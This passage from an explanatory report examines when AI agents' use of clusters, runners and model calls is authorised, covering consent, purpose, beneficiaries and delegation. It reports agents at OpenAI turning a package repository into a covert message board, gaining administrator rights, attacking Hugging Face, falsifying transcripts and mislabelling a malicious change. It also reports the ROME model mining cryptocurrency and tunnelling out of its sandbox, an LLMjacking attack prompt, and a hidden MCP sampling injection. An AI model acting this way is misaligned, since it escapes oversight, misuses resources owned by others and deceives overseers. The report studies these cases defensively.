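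Amazon relied on the same idea when it sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user, including inside the user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court suspended the ban about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

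The appeal depended on which party had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant captures screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's own machine contacts Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and classed the assistant as a tool, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) contrasts Perplexity with Power, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

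The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. They kept the ruling narrow, so it does not cover claims in contract or tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). It also leaves open whether the result would differ for an agent that has more autonomy or one that contacts a site directly from its maker's servers.

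The ruling does not make a shopper's consent binding on Amazon. The court decided that the shopper had entered the site, so it did not need to ask whether Perplexity had Amazon's consent. The law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's guest post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes a footnote in his comment on the post in which the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. He asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might have claims against them instead.

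On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a bid by Amazon, presumably this request, on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. In the latest ruling, the district judge cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The mobile version may matter because its requests take a different route to Amazon, though that is a guess from the reasoning in August. No court has yet decided the merits of the whole dispute.

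Amazon also relies on its contract with customers. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. In a notice to shoppers, Amazon said that access by an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon's claim is that shoppers who accepted those conditions can't let in an agent that the conditions exclude.

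Such claims can succeed even where a claim under the hacking law would fail. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

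Goldman sees a conflict. If every site can set legal traps in its terms, people will unknowingly break rules during ordinary browsing. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore them. The argument for deferring to the owner is stronger for a research cluster than for an online shop, because a cluster is not open to the public, its users agree to known terms, and each job takes computing time that another group could have used.

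The August reasoning applies only loosely to clusters. An agent that runs in the researcher's own session looks like her tool, so its jobs would count as her use of the cluster, much as Arizona and Purdue already treat them. If the agent connected to the cluster from its maker's servers, the maker would look more like Power. In both cases, someone still needs the cluster owner's consent.

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes this dependence on the owner explicit. Under section 17(5), a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if they aren't entitled to control that kind of access and don't have consent from someone who is. (Section 10 makes an exception for certain law-enforcement powers.) A working password provides neither the entitlement nor the consent. The researcher may run programs on the cluster because the university, which controls access to it, has consented, but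 she can't pass that consent on to a stranger by sharing her login.

However, the Act is a poor guide to the finer questions. Consent from any entitled person is enough, so if the university and the leader of B were both entitled to control the access, the researcher's access would not be unauthorised under the Act if either agreed, although authorisation in the wider sense requires both. The section also refers to programs and data, which do not include GPU-hours. A member of B who may already run programs on the cluster but charges her GPU-hours to the wrong project has probably broken the university's rules without committing unauthorised access.

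### Who must agree before the agent may charge project B

Slurm would let the agent charge project B for the 38 GPU-hours needed to rerun project A's failed job, because the researcher belongs to both projects. The table lists who has a say in that charge and adds a funder to the example.

| Party | What it decides | Has it agreed to this charge? |
|---|---|---|
| The university, which owns and runs the cluster | Whether agents may submit jobs, and whether hours may move between projects | No: computing units stay within their project |
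| A funder that paid for B's hours | The conditions of the award | No, if it paid for B's research only |
| The leader of B | Who may draw on B, and for which work | No: the leader admitted her to work on B |
| The researcher | Whether the agent may act under her login, and within what limits | No: she asked for a run in A |
| The model provider | How customers may use its service | Probably yes: its terms are unlikely to concern which project pays |

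The table omits A's leader, who has no authority over B's hours. If A's leader told the agent to use B, that would not authorise the use any more than the line in the log did.

The researcher can change only one of these answers. If she tells the agent to charge B, the instruction comes from its principal, but the other answers are still no. Even if she then asks the leader of B, who tells her to go ahead because 38 hours is less than 1% of B's 4,000, the charge is unauthorised. The leader may decide how B's members use B's hours, but cannot give those hours to A. The university would have to make an exception or change its rule, and the funder might have to agree as well. In the example she has no reason to ask, because A still has 10,000 hours.

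The result is different for a job that really belongs to B. The leader of B consented to her doing B's work when she joined, and the university and the funder consented when they granted the allocation. The remaining question is whether those consents extend to her agent. At a site with Arizona's rules, she would have to approve the submission herself, but at a site with Purdue's, the agent could submit it alone, with a time limit and B named as the account. If the leader has said nothing about agents, her membership probably covers one that she supervises closely. She should ask the leader before letting an agent use hundreds of B's hours on its own judgement.

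The researcher also has to notice when someone withdraws consent. Suppose the leader of project B writes to all members on a Friday that agents may no longer use the project. The agent still has her saved login, and Slurm still lists her as a member of B, so its jobs would run all weekend. Power Ventures was in a similar position after Facebook's letter, except that Facebook also tried to block its connection. Here the message goes to the researcher, not the agent, so the agent will keep using the project's hours without the leader's consent unless she stops it or passes the message on.

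If the rerun would also produce data that project B needs, B's leader may be entitled to let the agent charge it to B's allocation, depending on what that allocation is for.

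## What purpose the permission covers

The third step is to find out why the owner granted access and check whether the agent's use serves that purpose. The purpose usually appears in the same documents as the owner's consent.

One job may have to satisfy several purposes, because people often pass access on for a narrower purpose than the one they received it for. In the running example, the university granted project A hours for its research, A's leader admitted the researcher to work on part of that research, and the researcher let her agent use the hours only to repair one job. If the agent uses them for a different experiment in A, it serves the university's purpose but not the one for which the researcher gave it access.

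### How owners state a purpose

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has a service called Actions that rents out machines, called runners, to build and test software automatically. Its terms, which took effect on 27 April 2026, ban several uses outright, including cryptocurrency mining (GitHub, 2026). They also ban customers from using GitHub's own runners for any other activity "unrelated to the production, testing, deployment, or publication of the software project" whose repository (stored files) the job belongs to.

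This clause is easier to apply than a general limit to "research" because it names something to compare the work with. An agent fixing a bug in a program may run the program's tests on GitHub's machines but may not train an unrelated model there, even if the customer pays for the minutes. The ban on mining covers all runners, but this clause does not cover those that customers host themselves, presumably because GitHub has less reason to care what customers run on hardware it doesn't own.

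Some cases are still unclear. Suppose the researcher keeps her simulation code in a GitHub repository, and her agent moves the work to GitHub's machines because the cluster's queue is long. A short run to check a fix is testing. A full run to produce results for a paper is somewhat related to the software project, but it uses the software rather than building, testing, deploying or publishing it. Elsewhere in the same terms, GitHub says customers may use Actions only to develop and test their applications, which would exclude the full run. GitHub also bans work that burdens its servers out of proportion to the benefit for users, though it may allow a job of little benefit if the burden is also small.

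GitHub's list combines two forms of rule. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) call a rule prohibitive if it bans use for a particular purpose, and restrictive if it limits use to a list of purposes. The ban on mining is prohibitive, while the clause about the software project is restrictive in effect. The paper's analysis of plans shows that enforcing the two forms requires different evidence.

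### Comparing a stated purpose with the permitted ones

Computer scientists first worked on this problem to protect personal data. For example, a company might be allowed to use a customer's address to ship an order but not for marketing. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a way to attach "intended purposes" to each piece of data and compare them with the "access purpose" of each request. A computing site could attach purposes to an allocation in the same way.

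The purposes form a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. A small tree for project A might look like this:

- Research in A
  - Repair
    - Diagnosis
    - Rerun
  - New experiments
    - Parameter sweep

A parameter sweep is a series of runs that tries different values of one or more settings.

Whoever controls the resource lists allowed purposes and prohibited purposes. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also rules out everything below it and everything above it. If AP is the access purpose, the request complies when

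AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕

where AIP↓ is the set of allowed purposes and all those below them, and PIP↕ is the set of prohibited purposes and all those above or below them. A prohibition therefore overrides an allowance.

If the researcher allows only "repair", the system accepts "diagnosis" and "rerun" but refuses "parameter sweep". If she instead allows all research in A but prohibits sweeps, the system still accepts "rerun". It refuses "research in A" as a stated purpose because that purpose includes sweeps, and an agent could otherwise use the vague label to cover one.

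The result of a purpose check depends on how the system learns the purpose. In the method Byun and colleagues propose, users state their purpose with each request, and the system checks whether their role allows it. In their example, some members of a company's online marketing team send customers updates about its services. Administrators record that duty for those members, and only those members may give "service updates" as their purpose. The company can add other conditions, such as business hours or a particular machine.

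This method catches a request that states a purpose the data's policy excludes or the user has no right to claim. It does not check whether the work matches the stated purpose, so an agent that submits a sweep and labels it "diagnosis" would pass.

An agent's stated purpose is weaker evidence than a person's, though people can misstate their purposes too. The agent writes both the job and the label, so the label is not an independent check. If planted text has diverted the agent, the attacker may in effect have written the label as well. An agent that has drifted from its task may call a sweep "diagnosis" without intending to deceive, because it has come to treat the sweep as part of the diagnosis. The role check doesn't help much either, since an agent that runs under the researcher's login can claim every purpose she can.

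The label still has some use as a record. If an agent writes "diagnosis" and then submits ten jobs unrelated to the fault, a reviewer can see the mismatch. It is better for the researcher to state the purpose before the agent starts, somewhere the agent can't change it. The system or a reviewer can then compare each job with her statement instead of the agent's.

### Judging purpose from a plan

Making that comparison requires defining what it means for a job to serve a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing observe that earlier enforcement methods depended on someone having already labelled each action with its purpose. They propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

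One example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record to the practice and says he did so to reach a diagnosis, but he also stands to profit. If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyse, so the transfer could not have been for treatment. If the X-ray already made the problem obvious, the transfer was redundant, because he could have reached the diagnosis without it.

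An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to achieve it. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, the physician doesn't need to consult the first one. But once he has chosen the first, removing that referral and changing nothing else would leave him without a diagnosis. The referral is therefore non-redundant, which is the condition Tschantz and colleagues use.

To make this precise, they model the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices with uncertain results. It consists of the possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The reward measures how well the action serves the purpose. A strategy σ selects an action in every state, and its expected value from state q is

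V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ<sub>q′</sub> t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

Here r is the reward, t gives the probability of moving to the next state q′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An auditor finds the strategies with the highest value and discards any that include redundant actions. If no remaining strategy includes the person's action, the action was not for that purpose.

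If one of the strategies for a purpose includes the action, the auditor learns only that the action could have been for that purpose, since the same action can serve several. Restrictive rules, which list the permitted purposes, are therefore easier to enforce than prohibitive rules, which list forbidden ones. An auditor can prove that an agent broke a restrictive rule by showing that none of the permitted purposes explains the action. To prove that it broke a prohibitive rule, the auditor has to show that the forbidden purpose was the real one, and there may well be an innocent explanation. A site that wants to control how agents use its machines should therefore state what the machines are for, even if it also lists forbidden uses.

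A false label does not affect this method, because the auditor judges the action by what it could achieve. But someone has to build the model by listing the possible states and scoring how well each action serves the purpose. That may be feasible for a routine medical test but is much harder for research, where nobody knows what the next run will show.

The method also assumes that the actor plans well. An agent that takes a clumsy route to a legitimate goal could appear to be pursuing a different one. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that people usually pursue several purposes at once, and that the definitions cover only some of these cases.

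If the reward measures only the quality of a repair, the best plan includes a sweep that makes the repair slightly more reliable, even if the sweep uses a very large number of GPU-hours. To account for the use of shared computing, the auditor would have to subtract something from the reward for each GPU-hour.

### Messages in OpenAI's package repository

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI communicated with one another through a shared internal package repository, a service that stores programs for other computers to download. OpenAI had given them access to it so that they could install software when they needed to. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in an environment that OpenAI intended to keep separate from the others.

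*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes what followed. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

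If OpenAI had given the agents write access to the repository, the agents used a permission they held for a purpose it didn't cover. If they broke in to get that access, the first failure was in the permission system.

The clearest case is an earlier message board that agents created in May. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had given the agents shared credentials for installing packages, and that they used these credentials to post messages without exploiting a vulnerability. The agents had permission to write, but they used it for something other than packages. This account comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the events of May.

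In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the repository software to make themselves administrators. Heavy agent activity took the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators.

On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages. METR says this method needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and understands that the software was not explicitly designed to stop users from communicating. The programmer Simon Willison writes in his timeline that the method did not require a login. These accounts can both be true if the repository let any agent that could reach it write in this way.

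The agents therefore did not have to break in to post on the July board. OpenAI had not deliberately given them a way to communicate, but the system allowed it, so they had permission in this report's sense. The main failure was that they used this permission for a purpose it did not cover, although it was also wider than OpenAI intended. The agents exploited flaws to gain other access, including a route to the internet and, later in July, administrator rights again. In those cases the permission system failed, and the access was unauthorised whatever its purpose.

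Comparing the repository's contents with its purpose would have revealed the problem. The part that held the July messages contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that the agents were sharing. METR did an initial inspection of the rest and estimated that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the service, while most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests.

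On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to a test in which agents were misusing the repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The incident also shows that agents' descriptions of their own work can be misleading. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code project, and described the change as something harmless. METR relied on other AI agents to read the very long records, and the one that summarised this episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR also found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, although all of these cases were small tests. A reviewer who wants to know what an agent was doing should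 therefore prefer records that the agent cannot write to, such as the scheduler's.

### A sweep added to a repair

Scheduler records can still leave the purpose of a job unclear. Suppose the researcher's failed job had saved most of its progress before it ran out of memory. The agent raises the memory request and finishes the job with four GPUs in two hours, using 8 GPU-hours. It then submits a parameter sweep of ten runs, each using 3 GPU-hours, to see how the simulation behaves with different settings. The sweep brings the total to 38 GPU-hours, all charged to project A and within her limit of 40.

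The sweep is unauthorised because she asked only for a diagnosis and a rerun, though it may be good research for project A. Her limit was the most the repair could use, and she did not tell the agent to use up the remainder. The job would be repaired just as well without the sweep, so the sweep is redundant in Tschantz and colleagues' sense.

The same ten runs could be part of the repair if the job had failed for a different reason. If the simulation became unstable and the log doesn't show which setting would prevent this, trying several values is a reasonable way to find one that works. If the agent tries them one at a time and the third succeeds, it has used 9 GPU-hours on tests and needs another 8 to finish the job. The other seven runs would use 21 more GPU-hours without helping the repair.

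The two unsuccessful runs still count as part of the repair. The agent could have skipped them, but it didn't know that when it submitted them. Under the planning definition, an action can be for a purpose it fails to achieve, as long as it had some chance of success and belonged to a sensible plan. A reviewer should therefore judge each run by what the agent knew at the time.

The table gives four tests for telling a necessary step from a new objective, and applies them to the sweep in both cases.

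| Test | The job ran out of memory | The simulation became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Would the repair succeed without the sweep? | Yes | Probably not, unless someone already knows a setting that works |
| Does the evidence about the fault point to this step? | No: the log reports a lack of memory | Yes: the settings may be causing the instability |
| Can the agent say in advance what result would end the sweep? | No result bears on the repair, which is already complete | Yes: the first stable run |
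| What does the sweep produce? | New results that she didn't request | A working setting for the job she asked it to repair |

The first test works best when the task has a clear end, such as a finished job. When the end is less certain, the third is more useful because the agent has to commit to a stopping point before it sees the results. An agent that says it will stop at the first stable run and then continues for seven more is no longer doing the task it described. The amount of compute alone doesn't determine whether the permission covers the work, since some faults take a lot of compute to find, but adding 30 GPU-hours to an 8 GPU-hour repair is a good reason to ask first.

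These tests are least reliable when the agent can't complete its task by permitted means. In OpenAI's trials, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task can describe almost any further step as necessary, and breaking a rule is non-redundant if it is the only way to succeed.

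Each step an agent takes has to serve the task and stay within the purpose for which the owner granted the resource. If project A had no compute hours left, charging a rerun to project B might be the only way to finish the job that day, but B's hours would still be for B's research. The agent should then stop and report that it can't finish the job.

The sweep is easier to put right, because it is part of A's research and the researcher may be entitled to run it herself. After the repair, the agent can tell her that the job has finished, propose the ten runs and say that they would take 30 GPU-hours. If she agrees and the work falls within her part of the project, the same runs become authorised.

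## Who benefits from the use

Work that serves the right purpose can still benefit someone the resource owner never agreed to support. The fourth step is to identify who gains from the output and who bears the cost, then check whether the owner agreed to that.

The person who benefits from an agent's work may not be the one who asked for it. A student may tell an agent to run a simulation because his supervisor has promised the results to a company. The scheduler records the student's name, and the agent can't know about the promise unless someone mentions it.

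Knowing the purpose of a use doesn't settle who benefits from it either. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) Office of Inspector General investigates misuse of the foundation's money. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) describes a university that had NSF funds to upgrade its research equipment. When the lead researcher moved to a second university, the first bought the equipment and had it shipped directly to the second without NSF approval. The equipment was still for research, but a different institution benefited from it. The first university returned more than $100,000.

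Computing time can be diverted in the same way. A simulation may be the work that project A proposed, but if only a company sees the results, the university has paid for private research. The use also burdens more people than the one who receives the bill, because the project has fewer hours left, other groups wait longer in the queue, and someone pays for the agent's model calls.

### When a benefit to others is harmless

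Almost every computation benefits somebody besides the principal. Companies read published papers, labmates reuse each other's files, and the provider of the agent's language model earns money from each call. Resource owners expect these benefits and sometimes want them. ACCESS reserves its allocations for research intended for publication, presumably partly so that other people can use the results.

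One way to check whether an outside party's benefit is incidental is to ask whether the agent would have submitted the same job, with the same settings and for the same number of GPU-hours, if that party did not exist. If so, the benefit required no extra computing time. If the job would have been shorter, or would not have run at all, some of the computing time was used for the outside party's sake.

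A benefit can break the owner's terms even if it requires no extra resources. If a company receives results months before its competitors, it gains a commercial advantage, and a programme that bans financial gain may object even if the job ran no longer than necessary. The benefit is harmless if it requires no extra resources and the owner's terms don't exclude it. A site may also choose to tolerate small amounts of extra use, much as employers tolerate a few personal emails, but the user and her agent can't make that choice for the site.

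### Bitcoin mined on public supercomputers

In an older case, a human user's computing cost far more than it earned. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and people mine new coins by having computers do the heavy calculations behind it. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

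The public therefore paid at least $15 for each dollar's worth of bitcoin. Those jobs made sense only for someone who didn't have to pay for the machines. When a job's output is worth far less than the computing it takes, the payer and the beneficiary may well be different people. Research is a partial exception, because its results often have no market price.

The researcher claimed to be testing the computers. Neither university had authorised any tests, and both concluded that the use was unauthorised. They also reported that the researcher had connected remotely and might have tried to hide the activity, for instance by reaching one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and the NSF imposed a government-wide suspension.

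The researcher made an agreement with the NSF that included 100 hours of community service and 18 months of voluntary exclusion. NSF OIG reported that by March 2018 an auction of the bitcoin had returned almost $820,000 to the foundation, which is about 5.5 times the $150,000 of computing and at least 80 times the value that the inspector general gave in 2014.

The NSF gained more money than it lost because the price happened to rise. The mining was still unauthorised, because neither the NSF nor the universities had agreed to it when it happened. The money also couldn't replace the machine time that other researchers had missed. A reviewer who compares cost with gain should use the values at the time of the job. The comparison can suggest who benefits, but it doesn't show whether the owner consented.

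### GPUs diverted during the training of ROME

In the bitcoin case, investigators could point to a person who stood to gain, but a more recent mining case has no obvious beneficiary. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, a language model for agents. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* links the team behind ROME to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks by running commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems. The training system scored each attempt and adjusted the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

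The first sign of trouble came from outside the training system, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. These included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

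The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection that can let an outside computer past a firewall. The team also found that GPUs set aside for training had been mining cryptocurrency, which took capacity from training and raised its cost.

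No task prompt included instructions to mine or open a tunnel, and the tasks did not require either. The team concludes that both were "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally describes a means to some other end, but the report does not identify an end that the mining served. Live Science suggests that mining was a way for the agent to get a higher score, but the report does not show this, and the article also says that the trigger for the mining is unclear.

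The report also gives no figure for the GPU-hours lost or the currency mined, and it does not identify the wallet, the digital account that would have received the proceeds. Mining software normally needs a wallet address, which could have helped show who benefited. If the agent had copied the address from an example in software documentation, a stranger would have gained without knowing it. If the address came from text that someone had planted in a code package, that person would probably have benefited. The agent might also have made up an address that nobody controls, in which case nobody would have gained.

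Knowing who benefits can also help show what caused the mining. The logs are good evidence that the agent started it, but they could look much the same if the agent was obeying a hidden instruction in a file. A wallet address known to belong to a criminal group would suggest that someone planted such an instruction, while an invented address would fit the team's own explanation better.

The use was unauthorised whichever explanation is right. The team had set the GPUs aside for training, and it bore the cost of mining it had not agreed to. An owner can therefore stop such a job before finding out who benefits. The beneficiary matters afterwards, when the owner decides whether to change the training, search for planted text or call the police.

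### Stolen model access

Model calls are easier to divert than GPUs because diverting them takes only a working key or an unprotected address. Security researchers call the theft of access to someone else's language model "LLMjacking". In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an attack agent that depends on LLMjacking. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators took it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

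The prompt told the model to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency mining software. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for all the planning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that the tool's own modules would then scan other victims and mine cryptocurrency on their machines. The operators would thus gain from both the owner who paid for the model calls and the people whose machines did the mining.

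The decoy ran none of the agent's tools, so the prompt is evidence of what the operators intended but not of what they earned. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most were attempts to find models, try stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files. Symantec does not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims they compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

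Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) cites figures from researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, who found that some real victims received bills of up to $1 million. In one case, a thief supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. As with the bitcoin, the theft probably cost the victim far more than the seller earned.

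Here several people along a chain benefit. The thief sells the key, the service sells access, and the subscriber gets cheap answers. Some subscribers may not know that the access is stolen, but the low price is a hint, since Help Net Security puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes another marketplace that sold hijacked access at a 40 to 60% discount.

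The security company CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for attacks that generate model calls only to increase the victim's bill, according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. In such a case, an investigator who looks only for someone using the output would find no one.

### Tool servers that borrow the user's model

A tool can also use a user's model calls for its own work without stealing a key. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. A program called a server provides the tools, and a client inside the user's application connects to it. MCP's sampling feature lets the server send the client a prompt for the user's model to answer. Under the specification, the server needs no key of its own, so the user or her employer pays for the answer.

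It is usually reasonable for a tool's server to call the user's model. Suppose the researcher's agent uses a tool that summarises code. The server reads the file, uses her model to summarise it and returns the result. She pays for the call, but she gets the summary she wanted.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious version of such a tool. When the user asked for a summary, the server added a hidden request for a fictional story to the prompt. The model wrote both, but the application displayed only the summary. The server received the story, and the user paid for about 1,000 extra words. A story is no use to an attacker, but the same method could get a model to write advertising or answer questions from the server operator's customers.

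Unit 42 tested only one unnamed coding application and cautions that others may display the full output or warn the user. Still, the test shows that a server can hide its own work inside a request the user made. The Model Context Protocol's documentation page *Sampling* states that each sampling request must belong to a request from the client. That rule would stop a server from using the model without a client request, but it would not prevent the hidden story, because the user had asked for the summary.

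The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to review and refuse each sampling request. A user who read the whole prompt would have seen the request for a story. The client must respect the maximum length in the request, but the server chooses that length, so the limit protects the user only if her software rejects high values.

The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026, so developers should stop building on it. It will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives low adoption and complexity as the main reasons and lists better security as a further advantage. It recommends that servers that need a model call a provider directly. The server's operator then pays the provider and may pass the cost on to the user.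 The user can see that price and decline it, but she may never notice an extra thousand words that sampling adds to her own bill.

### Evidence of who benefits

These cases suggest several kinds of evidence for identifying a beneficiary, none of them reliable alone.

| Evidence | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the output goes | Who can read the results | The address may be disguised, or many people may be able to read the same folder |
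| Payment records | Who earned money from the work | The money may go through someone else's company, and a favour leaves no payment |
| Later use of the results | Who found them valuable | Anyone may use a published result, and the use may come years later |
| The content of the job or the model calls | What kind of user the work serves | It may reveal the kind of service without revealing who runs it |
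| Names of accounts and jobs | Who claims to have needed the work | An attacker or an agent can choose a misleading name |

Destinations and names are easy to fake. In one of the Google and Mandiant cases, an attacker registered an internet address that resembled that of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's model access to a resale business. Anyone who glanced at the traffic might have thought it was staying inside the company. Help Net Security also reports that another attacker disguised a secret account as an internal tool for optimising bills.

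Tracing payments is harder to evade, but it takes longer. In a case from the inspector general's 2018 report, prosecutors accused the former financial director of a non-profit organisation of stealing grant money. The director allegedly set up companies in other people's names to conceal "the true beneficiary". A bank record would have shown a payment to one of those companies, but an investigator would still have had to find out who controlled it.

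If the owner keeps the content of model calls, it can give clues about who benefits. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes how researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to a cloud account in 2024 and recorded what the hijackers did with it. The account received more than 75,000 prompts over two days, most of them sexual roleplay with invented characters. The researchers inferred that someone was running a commercial-style chatbot on the account. The prompts showed what the customers were asking for but did not identify the operator. Keeping full prompts is also a risk on a research cluster, since they may contain unpublished data or personal information.

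How the output is later used is the weakest evidence of what someone intended. The NSF received almost $820,000 from the mined bitcoin, but that doesn't show that the researcher mined it for the NSF. A reviewer can be more confident when two independent records agree, such as a company's folder and a contract under which that company pays for the data.

### A rerun that also helps a company

In the running example, suppose one of the researcher's collaborators on project A also works for a company that could use the simulation in a product. The agent repairs the failed job and reruns it in project A for 38 GPU-hours, within the researcher's limit of 40. The rerun produces the results the project needs, which the company also wants.

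If the team publishes the results and the company reads the paper, the company's benefit is incidental. The job would have taken 38 GPU-hours whether or not the company read the paper, and the university granted the time for research that others could read.

Suppose the company instead gets a copy of the output as soon as the job finishes. Making the copy uses no extra GPU time, but it gives the company a head start. This may be acceptable if A's project description names the company as a partner and the team will publish everything. If the description doesn't mention the company, the researcher should ask A's leader, who may need to ask the university. If the company wants the results kept secret, the arrangement breaks the university's terms, and the leader can't waive them.

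The timing of the arrangement also matters. If the collaborator sends the files to the company without telling anyone after the agent has finished, the rerun was still authorised, because the agent ran a job that A needed, on the instructions of someone entitled to give them. The collaborator may have broken the rules on sharing data, but that is separate from whether the use of the GPUs was authorised.

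The hardest case to notice uses little computing. Suppose the collaborator has added a setting to the job's configuration file that makes the job calculate an extra table for the company. The table adds 2 GPU-hours, so the rerun takes 40, which is exactly the researcher's limit. Slurm records her name, project A and 40 GPU-hours, and nothing in that record looks wrong.

The 38 GPU-hours for A's results are authorised. The job used the other 2 only because of the company, so they are authorised only if the university has agreed to support the company's work. They are only 5% of the total, and the university might well agree, or let the company pay for them, but neither the researcher nor the collaborator can agree on its behalf.

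The agent may be the only one to read the configuration file closely before the job starts. An output folder with the company's name on it would be a reason to ask who benefits. It would prove little, though, because A's team might have chosen that folder for its own backups. The agent can finish its task without resolving the question if it switches off the extra table, runs the job for 38 GPU-hours, and tells the researcher what it left out and why.

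## How authority passes from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

An agent can start sub-agents and give each one part of a task, and a sub-agent can do the same. The process that uses a resource may therefore be several delegations away from the person who asked for the work. The fifth step is to follow this chain from the principal to the process that submitted the job or made the model call, and to check each link. A link is sound if the party passing on the authority had it, was allowed to pass it on, and has not since withdrawn it.

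Just as the researcher can't give her agent rights that she lacks, the agent can't give a sub-agent rights that it didn't receive from her. Under this rule, called attenuation, each step may narrow the authority but never widen it.

### Impersonation and delegation

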